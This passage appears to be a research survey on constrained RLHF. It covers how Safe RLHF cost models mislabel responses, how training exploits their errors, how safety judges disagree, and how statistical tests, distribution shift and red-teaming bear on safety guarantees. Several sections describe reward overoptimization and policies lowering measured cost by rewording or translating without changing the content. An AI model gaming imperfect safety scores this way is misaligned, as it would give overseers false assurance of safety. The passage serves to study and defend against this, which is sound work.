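*Certifiable Safe RLHF* found that the Safe RLHF cost model flags many safe responses as unsafe. The paper compared it with a new classifier on the Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the responses that each marked safe. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed about 86 of them. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and the experts agreed about 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have flagged at least 628 responses that experts considered safe. One example is a refusal that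 calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical", which the paper takes as a sign that the cost model reacts to keywords. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones containing alarming words, the cost model scored 0.07 on the same model's responses, compared with 0.89 for human judges.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, whose Safe RLHF cost model scored about 91% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe on other prompts. Different prompts or a different way of converting the scores may explain part of the gap. Sensitivity to keywords is still a plausible weakness, and it may also lead the cost model to give a low score to a harmful answer in neutral language.

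### From measured cost to true cost

Let $\hat c$ be the learned cost and $c^\star$ the true one, for example the score that a perfect model of the chosen annotators would give. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^\star]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c]+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^\star-\hat c]}_{e(\pi)}.$$

The error $e(\pi)$ is the true cost minus the measured cost, averaged over the trained policy's own responses, so it is positive when the cost model underestimates their cost. If the measured cost is at most $b$, the true cost is at most $b+e(\pi)$. A developer who knows that $e(\pi)$ is at most 1 can guarantee a true cost of at most 0 by training with a limit of −1. This requires a bound on the error but no assumption about duality or convergence.

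Test accuracy does not provide that bound, because the test responses come from an earlier model, and training then favours responses with low measured costs. Suppose 999 in 1,000 reference responses have a cost of −3, which the cost model scores correctly. The remaining one is harmful and has a true cost of 3, but the cost model gives it −4. All responses have the same reward, $\beta=0.1$, and the limit on average cost is −3.5.

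| | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful responses | 0.1% | 50% |
| Average measured cost | −3.001 | −3.5 |
| Average true cost | −2.994 | 0 |
| Average error, $e(\pi)$ | 0.007 | 3.5 |

The duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier is 0.69, and the Gibbs policy meets the limit exactly. The cost model classifies 99.9% of the reference model's responses correctly. But half of the trained model's responses are harmful, because it could get a learned cost below −3 only by producing the one response that the cost model misclassifies.

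The example is extreme, but the selection effect is general. Underestimating a response's cost by $\delta$ multiplies its weight in the Gibbs policy by $e^{\lambda\delta/\beta}$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an underestimate of 0.5 makes a response about 148 times as likely relative to the others. When harmful answers are also useful, the reward adds to the effect, because training favours useful answers whose harm the cost model misses.

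One can bound $e(\pi)$ by multiplying the average absolute error on reference responses by the largest factor by which training raises any response's probability. In the example, that factor is 500, so the bound is $500\times0.007=3.5$. For real models the factor can be very large. Choosing among more candidates at inference time carries the same risk. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that with imperfect scores, best-of-$N$ need not approach the optimum as $N$ grows.

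### Coverage and pessimism

Latham and Moharrami bound the error for a fixed set of comparisons collected before training. They assume each true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. The weights are identifiable only if the compared responses differ in every direction of the feature space. If paired responses never differed in, say, how much chemical detail they gave, the comparisons would carry no information about the weight on that feature. If only a few pairs differed in it, the weight would be identifiable but poorly estimated.

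With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in every response's score is then at most

$$\varepsilon=C\,\big(2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d+\log(3/\delta))}{Ns}},$$

provided the number of comparisons, $N$, is large enough and the true and estimated scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. (This leaves out a small regularization term.) Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $s$ measures how much the compared responses vary in the least-covered direction. When the responses come from the reference model, $s$ cannot exceed $2/d$.

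The bound requires far more data than anyone has. Latham and Moharrami's simulation uses 768 features and about 74,000 comparisons. With that many features, the best possible $s$, 95% confidence, $B=1$ and $C=1$, getting $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 would take about 5 billion comparisons. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 would multiply that number by about 5 million, because comparisons provide little information about the size of a difference when one response almost always wins. Latham and Moharrami also give a tighter bound for the average error of a particular policy, which is the quantity used in the transfer inequality.

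The conservative algorithm handles the remaining uncertainty with pessimism, assuming that the estimate errs in the harmful direction. It tightens the limit by $\varepsilon$ and searches for a multiplier whose policy meets the tighter limit under the estimated scores. If the error bound holds, that policy also meets the original limit under the true scores. If the algorithm cannot find a policy that beats the tighter limit, it stops without returning one. A true Slater margin above $2\varepsilon$ is enough to avoid this.

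Errors in the reward are much cheaper than errors in the cost. Let $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_c$ be the two error bounds and $R$ the largest multiplier the search allows. Apart from a term that shrinks as the search continues, the policy loses at most

$$\min\Big\{2\varepsilon_r,\frac{\varepsilon_r^2}{2\beta}\Big\}+2R\,\varepsilon_c.$$

With $\beta=0.3$, $R=5$ and both errors equal to 0.1, the reward error contributes 0.017 and the cost error contributes 1. The reward error contributes little because it moves the policy only slightly away from an optimum where the objective is nearly flat. A cost error forces a tighter limit, and the multiplier is the rate at which the optimal objective falls as the limit tightens. This suggests spending more of an annotation budget on harmlessness judgements when the constraint is tight.

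The theorem covers an average over a known prompt distribution and assumes that the algorithm can compute the Gibbs policy exactly. If no weighted sum of the features matches people's judgements, some error remains however much data there is.

Latham and Moharrami's simulation does not test the certificate. They used pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and maximized the safety score subject to a minimum helpfulness score. The policy only had to choose between two existing responses to each prompt. The estimated violation fell from 0.24 to 0.0006 on the training data and was zero on the test data. They measured the violation with the same learned scores they had optimized, and they warn that this result does not establish true feasibility.

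### Training against an imperfect score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced an experimental setting in which the true score is available. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human annotators and labels the data used to train a second, proxy reward model. Researchers then optimize a language model against the proxy and track both scores. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes, the proxy score usually keeps rising, while the gold score improves for a while and then often falls. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes this to uncertainty about the reward and to the shift away from the responses in the training data. It proposes another form of pessimism, in which the language model is trained against an adversarially chosen reward model.

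Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used CMDP methods to prevent overoptimization. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards: similarity to a reference reply, and whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the model with other measures of text quality and diversity. As either reward rose, the evaluation score improved up to a turning point, which they call a proxy point, and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately.

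They then used the proxy points as constraints. One version keeps the model as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The multiplier can become negative, which pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. This improved the evaluation score compared with ordinary training, but finding the proxy points takes either several training runs or repeated measurements of the true score during one run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same method to a learned reward model and uses a gold model to find the proxy point.

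Safe RLHF's constraint partly protects the cost model in this way, because the multiplier falls once the policy meets the limit, and training then pushes the policy less to exploit the cost model's errors. A stricter limit keeps that push strong for longer, so lowering $b$ can increase $e(\pi)$ as well as the intended safety margin. Safe RLHF has no similar limit on the reward.

### Disagreement between safety judges

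In practice, the value of $c^\star$ depends on who judges the responses, although it has so far stood for a single true cost. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety classifiers on responses from models that look up documents before answering. Overall, LlamaGuard flagged 14% of responses, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 for the other two pairs.

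At those rates, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma would label roughly 14% of responses differently, and ShieldGemma would pass about two in five of the responses that LlamaGuard flags. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than LlamaGuard did, but more about explosives and chemical weapons. Two models trained with the same limit but different classifiers could therefore be harmful in different areas.

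In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge GPT-4o-mini's responses. The judges agreed more on violence and crime than on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. More data would not remove this disagreement, because the judges apply different standards. The violence category was also easier to judge, since most of its responses were refusals or standard disclaimers.

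The researchers then translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge repeated its verdict. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. On safety, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for violence and from 0.09 to 0.58 for advice, excluding one judge for which it could not be calculated. The judge with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching verdicts almost 99% of the time, but only because it gave nearly every response the same verdict. If a cost model has the same weakness, training can lower the measured cost by changing a response's wording or language without changing its content.

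### Relabelling, ensembles and direct checks

The usual reply is that developers update the cost model between rounds of training. In Safe RLHF, each round's new labels let the next cost model learn from the previous one's mistakes, because the responses those mistakes made common would appear often in the new data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this strategy with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxy models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter language model. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive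 at those divergences.

The gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Comparing whole distributions of scores also showed a mismatch at high divergence that was not visible in the averages. The best approach was to train the proxy on the data from all rounds and restart the language model from its original version each time. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, training could not undo earlier over-optimization. Safe RLHF resembles this weaker approach because it uses the previous model as the next reference model. However, Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a thousandth of Safe RLHF's, so their models could move much further in each round.

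Ensembles had more mixed results. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the proxy models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging came close to the best approach by the fourth round, as did taking the lowest reward from any model. The equivalent pessimistic choice for a cost is the highest score in the ensemble. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when they all learned the same blind spot from the same annotators.

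These experiments used a reward model as the judge and had no cost constraint. They support relabelling as a way to reduce $e(\pi)$, but they do not show how large $e(\pi)$ is for a particular cost model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* removes, in theory, the dependence on existing data by collecting comparisons for responses that the data cover poorly.

After training, a developer can estimate how often the model's responses are unsafe by having people label a random sample of them. If none of 1,000 responses is unsafe, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This check doesn't use the cost model, and it needs no assumption about coverage because the sample comes from the trained policy. The sample has to be new, because reusing one that helped choose the checkpoint would make the unsafe rate look too low. Dai and colleagues used a human evaluation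 of this kind to find that 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses were harmful. That result is better evidence of safety than the average cost that training controlled.

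## From training prompts to deployment prompts

A limit on average cost is defined over a distribution of prompts. Training measures the average on a finite sample, and users then send prompts of their own. Inferring the average cost in deployment from the measured average therefore takes two steps. The first is from the sample to the distribution it came from, which a standard statistical test can justify. The second is from that distribution to the distribution of users' prompts, which requires assumptions about how prompts may change.

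### Testing the finished model

The usual approach to the first step comes from the Seldonian framework, named after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed it for machine learning in general. They place the constraint on the algorithm rather than on any one solution:

$$\Pr\big(g(\mathrm{alg}(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

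Here $D$ is the data, $\mathrm{alg}(D)$ is what the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures bad behaviour and is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The user chooses $g$ and the tolerated failure probability $\delta$, and the designer must build an algorithm that satisfies the inequality.

In one of their examples, algorithms predict the grades of 43,303 university students. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, while the Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other with about 95% probability. In another, an algorithm adjusts insulin doses for a simulated patient. Over 200 trials, a standard method often recommended changes that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian method never did, because it kept the existing treatment until the data supported a change.

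Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to constrained RLHF. In their method, HC-RLHF, $g$ is the expected cost minus the limit $b$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a model on the first set, with a stricter limit than $b$.
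3. Sample a response to each test prompt, score it with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the expected cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most $b$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and leave the developer to keep the old model or collect more data.

The test set has to be separate because training has already selected weights that give low costs on the training prompts. If the $m$ test scores have mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is

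$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 for a large sample at 95% confidence.

The paper's pseudocode compares this bound with 0 instead of the limit $b$. This makes no difference when the limit is 0, but with a limit of −9, a model that averaged −5 would wrongly pass. Subtracting the limit from each score first, as the paper's definition of $g$ does, fixes this. The cost model also needs safety labels, because Chittepu and colleagues train it only on comparisons, which leaves its zero point arbitrary.

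### How large a margin the sample needs

The t-test is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption. If every score lies between $l$ and $u$, the expected cost is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

$$\bar c+(u-l)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* assumes such a range for its theorems. A cost network does not guarantee one, but a developer can impose it by clipping the scores. The table gives the required margins at 95% confidence for scores between −20 and 20. The t-test column assumes a standard deviation of 5.

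| Test prompts | Margin from Hoeffding | Margin from the t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.90 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

With 1,000 test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality certifies a limit of 0 only if the measured average is at most −1.55, while the t-test certifies it if the average is at most −0.26. The Hoeffding margin is larger because it allows for the worst distribution of scores within the range.

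The t-test can fail when high costs are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's responses has a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −0.01. The true average is about 0.01, slightly over the limit. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of including no high-cost response, and the test then passes the model, although it should wrongly pass a model only 5% of the time. But the violations missed this way are small. If a kind of response has more than a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, its frequency is below 0.3%, and with scores between −20 and 20 it can add at most 0.12 to the average.

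### What the test promises

The test does not depend on how the model was trained. A duality gap, an oscillating multiplier or a hand-picked checkpoint may make a model more likely to fail, but a pass is still valid as long as nobody used the test prompts to choose the checkpoint. For a developer who wants to know whether a particular model meets an average limit, this measurement is far more useful than the convergence theorems of CMDP theory.

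However, the probability applies to the whole procedure, not to the models it returns. Suppose training always produces a model slightly over the limit. At 95% confidence, the test rejects at least 95% of these models, but every model that passes violates the limit. The guarantee still holds because "No Solution Found" counts as safe.

The guarantee weakens if a developer retrains after each rejection, even if each new model is tested on fresh prompts. Over five attempts at 95% confidence, the chance of accepting a model that violates the limit can be as high as 23%. Using 99% confidence for each attempt keeps that chance below 5%. Reusing the same prompts is worse, since the developer may adapt the model to them.

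### Experiments with HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues first ran the procedure 30 times on the small model Qwen2-1.5B, using datasets of 1,000 prompts, a limit of 0 and $\delta=0.1$. Every candidate passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out dataset. Even if the runs had been independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. They were not fully independent, because the datasets were resampled from the same data. Since the test never had to reject a candidate, the experiment does not show how well it catches bad ones.

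In the second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 for the test, and tried five limits. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. The researchers caution that they ran each setting only once.

The stricter training limit probably explains this result better than the test does. During training, HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost:

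$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $B$ is the batch size. With 128 responses per batch, 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the model has to beat the limit by about 2.5 points in training. The final test requires a margin of only 0.1. Safe RLHF with a limit of −11.5 might therefore have met −9 as well.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, HC-RLHF's Llama model beat Safe RLHF's on 100 unseen prompts, by 55% to 30% for helpfulness and 46% to 29% for harmlessness. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable value of the training objective, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from another difference in training.

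All of these prompts came from the same source as the training data. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the prompt distribution does not change. They add that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or users may reword them to avoid detection.

### How far a margin stretches when prompts change

Let $C(x)$ be the model's average cost on prompt $x$, and suppose it always lies between $-M$ and $M$. If training prompts follow a distribution $P$ and users' prompts follow $Q$, then

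$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-\mathbb{E}_P[C]=\sum_x\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)\,C(x)\le M\sum_x|Q(x)-P(x)|=2M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to each prompt. It equals the share of prompts that must be replaced to turn $P$ into $Q$, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no prompt in common.

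With $M=20$, each 0.01 of distance can raise the average cost by 0.4. A model whose cost averages −3 on the training distribution is therefore guaranteed to meet a limit of 0 only if the distance is at most 0.075. The bound is tight, because if the model averages −20 on 7.5% of prompts and users replace these with prompts on which it averages 20, the overall average rises by exactly 3.

Sampling error also reduces this margin. If −3 is the average measured on 1,000 test prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 1.55 points. The remaining 1.45 points allow for a distance of only 0.036 between the training and deployment prompt distributions.

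For text, even these small distances are unrealistic. Total variation treats two prompts as entirely different even if they differ by only one character. If every user started adding "please" to the end of a question, the distance could be close to 1 although the risk had hardly changed. A developer also cannot estimate the distance from samples, because two samples of long prompts rarely have a prompt in common, even when they come from the same source.

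### A new kind of prompt

It is more practical to sort prompts into kinds, such as topics or languages, and to ask how their shares might change. Suppose the model averages −3 on the kinds of prompts it was trained on and 6 on a new kind. If the new kind makes up a share $w$ of users' prompts, the overall average is

$$-3(1-w)+6w=9w-3,$$

which exceeds 0 once $w$ is above one third. If the new kind averaged 1, its share could reach 75%, and if it averaged 20, only 13%.

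The total variation distance in this example is also $w$, because the new prompts never occur in training. The general bound guarantees the limit only for $w$ up to 0.075, although the limit actually holds for $w$ up to 0.33. Calculating the larger figure requires knowing how the model behaves on the new prompts, which the developer cannot learn from the training distribution.

A developer who can read a sample of real conversations can estimate the share and average cost of each kind, and can repeat the HC-RLHF test on recent prompts without retraining. A pass then applies to the period the prompts came from. The developer should not test only the overall average, because it can hide a kind of conversation with a high cost. When the kind with an average cost of 6 makes up 10% of conversations, the overall average is −2.1, which comfortably satisfies the constraint.

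### Constraints over a set of prompt distributions

Training can also require the limit to hold for every distribution in a set $\mathcal U$:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le b.$$

For a single-turn model, enforcing the cost limit under every prompt distribution $Q$ in a set keeps the problem convex, because expected cost under each fixed $Q$ is linear in the response distribution and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The duality gap is therefore still zero if a single policy keeps expected cost strictly below the limit under every distribution in the set. The argument works because the prompt arrives before the model acts, so the model can't affect which prompt distributions are possible.

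The earlier example had two equally common prompts, with a cost of 1 for harmful responses and −1 for safe ones. Under an average cost limit of 0, the best policy gives the harmful response 27% of the time for the first prompt and 73% for the second. If the second prompt's share rises to three quarters, this policy's expected cost rises from 0 to 0.23.

If the limit must hold for both mixes, the best policy gives the harmful response half the time for each prompt, the same policy that a per-prompt limit produces. Guarding against a single alternative mix has removed all the offsetting between the two prompts.

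Each distribution $Q_k$ in a finite set has its own multiplier $\lambda_k$, and together they determine how strongly training penalizes cost on a given prompt:

$$\lambda(x)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{Q_k(x)}{P(x)}.$$

In the example, the multipliers are 0.5 for the original mix and 1 for the alternative, which gives effective penalties of 1 and 2 on the two prompts. Training at fixed multipliers is still ordinary RLHF with a weighted cost. But every prompt that matters has to appear in training, since the ratio is undefined where $P(x)=0$.

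Requiring the average limit to hold for every possible mix of, say, 20 kinds of prompts is the same as requiring it to hold for each kind separately. This needs 20 multipliers, far fewer than a limit for each prompt would need, and 20 tests. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, each test has to run at 99.75% confidence, which raises the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 prompts per kind from 1.55 to 2.19.

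The constraint stays convex even if a user studies the finished model and then picks the worst prompt, because the worst-case cost over prompts is a maximum of linear functions. But a developer can train and test only on prompts that someone has found or generated.

### Agents in uncertain environments

An agent that uses tools faces further uncertainty because its environment may respond differently after release. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warned that strong duality may not hold in this setting, and Ma et al. confirmed this with a counterexample.

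In Ma et al.'s example, an agent collects reward in state A but also has to spend some time in state B. From A it can stay or try to move to B, and from B it always returns to A. Attempts to move fail with a probability between 25% and 75%. Reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed, because the agent then spends more time away from A, but the required time in B is hardest to reach when attempts usually fail. Ma et al. illustrate the gap with a required discounted time in B of 1, but at their discount factor of 0.5 no policy can exceed 0.22. With a requirement of 0.1, the gap remains but is smaller.

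| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case time in B |
|---|---|---|
| Try to move 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Try to move 37% of the time | 1.755 | 0.089 |
| Choose once at the start: always try (45%) or never try (55%) | 1.755 | 0.100 |

The first row shows the best feasible memoryless policy. The dual value is 1.755, so the duality gap is about 0.03. The policy in the third row closes the gap by choosing at random once, at the start of the episode. In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy would have the same occupancy measure as this random choice. Here, a memoryless policy would have to match it at both failure probabilities, 25% for the reward and 75% for the constraint, and none does. The policy in the second row matches the reward but falls short on the constraint.

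Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove the general version of this remedy in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. If the agent may draw one policy at random at the start of each episode, strong duality holds again under Slater's condition.

A language-model agent may not need a separate random draw, because its first action can serve as one if its context holds everything it has done so far. In the example, the agent would try to move with probability 45% on the first step and then repeat that choice for the rest of the episode. This produces the same behaviour as the third row at any failure probability. The gap may remain if the agent drops or summarizes earlier steps and loses the record of its first action, or if the network does not learn to use that record.

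Solving the dual problem is also harder for agents. Reward and cost each have their own worst-case environment, so a fixed multiplier no longer combines them into the single reward $r-\lambda c$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, the usual method of choosing the best action state by state cannot solve the combined problem.

Ma et al. propose a method that avoids multipliers. At each step, it reduces the constraint violation if the policy violates the constraint in the worst case, and otherwise improves the reward. It also records the best feasible policy so far. In a simulated task with a car in a valley, a policy trained for ordinary gravity broke the speed limit much more than their policy did when gravity was stronger than expected.

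Their convergence theorem leaves an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set. It also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability. For a text agent, each state is a different transcript, so this minimum is at most one divided by the number of possible transcripts.

### Measurements on unseen prompts

Some of the safety from constrained training carries over to new prompts. In the RAD study, Chittepu and colleagues compared models on HarmBench, whose adversarial prompts they had not used to train or select the models. GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF's response less harmful than the starting model's in 68% of comparisons and more harmful in 11.5%. It judged the RAD versions' responses less harmful in 67% to 77%. These figures are relative, so they do not measure the share of responses that were harmful.

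*Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares its own method with Safe RLHF on unseen prompts. On 500 ordinary prompts, responses from both methods tended to have high reward and low cost. On 120 adversarial prompts, 98 of the Safe RLHF responses were unsafe (82%), compared with 14 for the new method (12%). The new method was trained to satisfy the same classifier that scored the responses, which favours it in the comparison but does not explain why Safe RLHF produced so many unsafe responses.

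In the original Safe RLHF evaluation, people judged 2.45% of the final model's responses harmful. The judges and prompts differ, so the gap between 2.45% and 82% does not measure the effect of adversarial prompts alone. As a rough illustration, if those were the rates for ordinary and adversarial prompts, more than 5% of all responses would be harmful once adversarial prompts made up about 3% of the total.

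A change of language affects how safety is measured as well as how the model responds. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automated judges often changed their safety verdicts when the same response was translated. If a cost model was trained mainly on English, a low average cost in another language could mean that the responses are safer or that the cost model misses harm. Speakers of the language would have to label a sample of responses to determine which.

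### Conversations

A limit on responses to single prompts does not cover a whole conversation. If each reply has a 2.45% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, there is a 16% chance that at least one of seven replies is harmful. The risk per reply can also change, because later prompts contain the model's own earlier answers and the user's reactions to them. The distribution of prompts then depends on the policy, as it does for agents.

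Two studies from 2026 measured this on models that were not specifically trained with a cost constraint. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play companion characters. For eight of them, the share of unsafe dialogues rose with every increase in length, from one turn to three, five and seven. Among the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, only 16% did so in the first reply, and another 16% did so in the sixth or seventh.

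*TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later included an unsafe one. First-turn results were also an imperfect way to rank the models. One model gave unsafe first replies in 25.8% of conversations, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

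These rates show that a test on opening prompts can miss most of the failures in longer conversations, though the rates themselves cannot be applied directly to a model trained with Safe RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* includes a multi-turn test, but its five scenarios are too few to estimate a rate.

The HC-RLHF test would still work if each data point were an entire conversation, scored for example by its most harmful reply. The developer would need real or simulated users to respond to the new model, since old transcripts show only how users reacted to a previous model. The margin would then depend on the number of independent conversations, not the number of replies.

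### What repeated red-teaming adds

The red-teaming between rounds of Safe RLHF partly addresses these problems by moving the training distribution towards prompts on which the model fails, including some that ordinary users would rarely send.

A model can meet a limit on average cost while failing on these prompts. Suppose they make up 2% of the training data and every response to them has the maximum cost of 20. If the cost averages −3.5 on all other prompts, the overall average is −3.03, which still meets the limit of −3 from the last two rounds. A separate limit for the attack prompts, with its own multiplier, would prevent low costs elsewhere from offsetting these failures.

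Even with a separate limit, the new round covers only attacks that people found against the previous model. Attackers can search again once training ends, and the prompts they find are not a random sample from any distribution the developer tested. Passing a test on old attacks therefore gives no confidence bound for new ones.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other continuously rather than in occasional rounds. It does not use a cost constraint, but its results suggest how much continuous red-teaming can achieve. Across four kinds of attack, success rates fell from 45–62% to 7–25% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 34–49% to 9–24% against Llama-3.1-8B. The most successful kind of attack against the trained Qwen model still worked more than three times as often as the least successful, so a developer who tested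 only the least successful kind would have seriously underestimated the risk.
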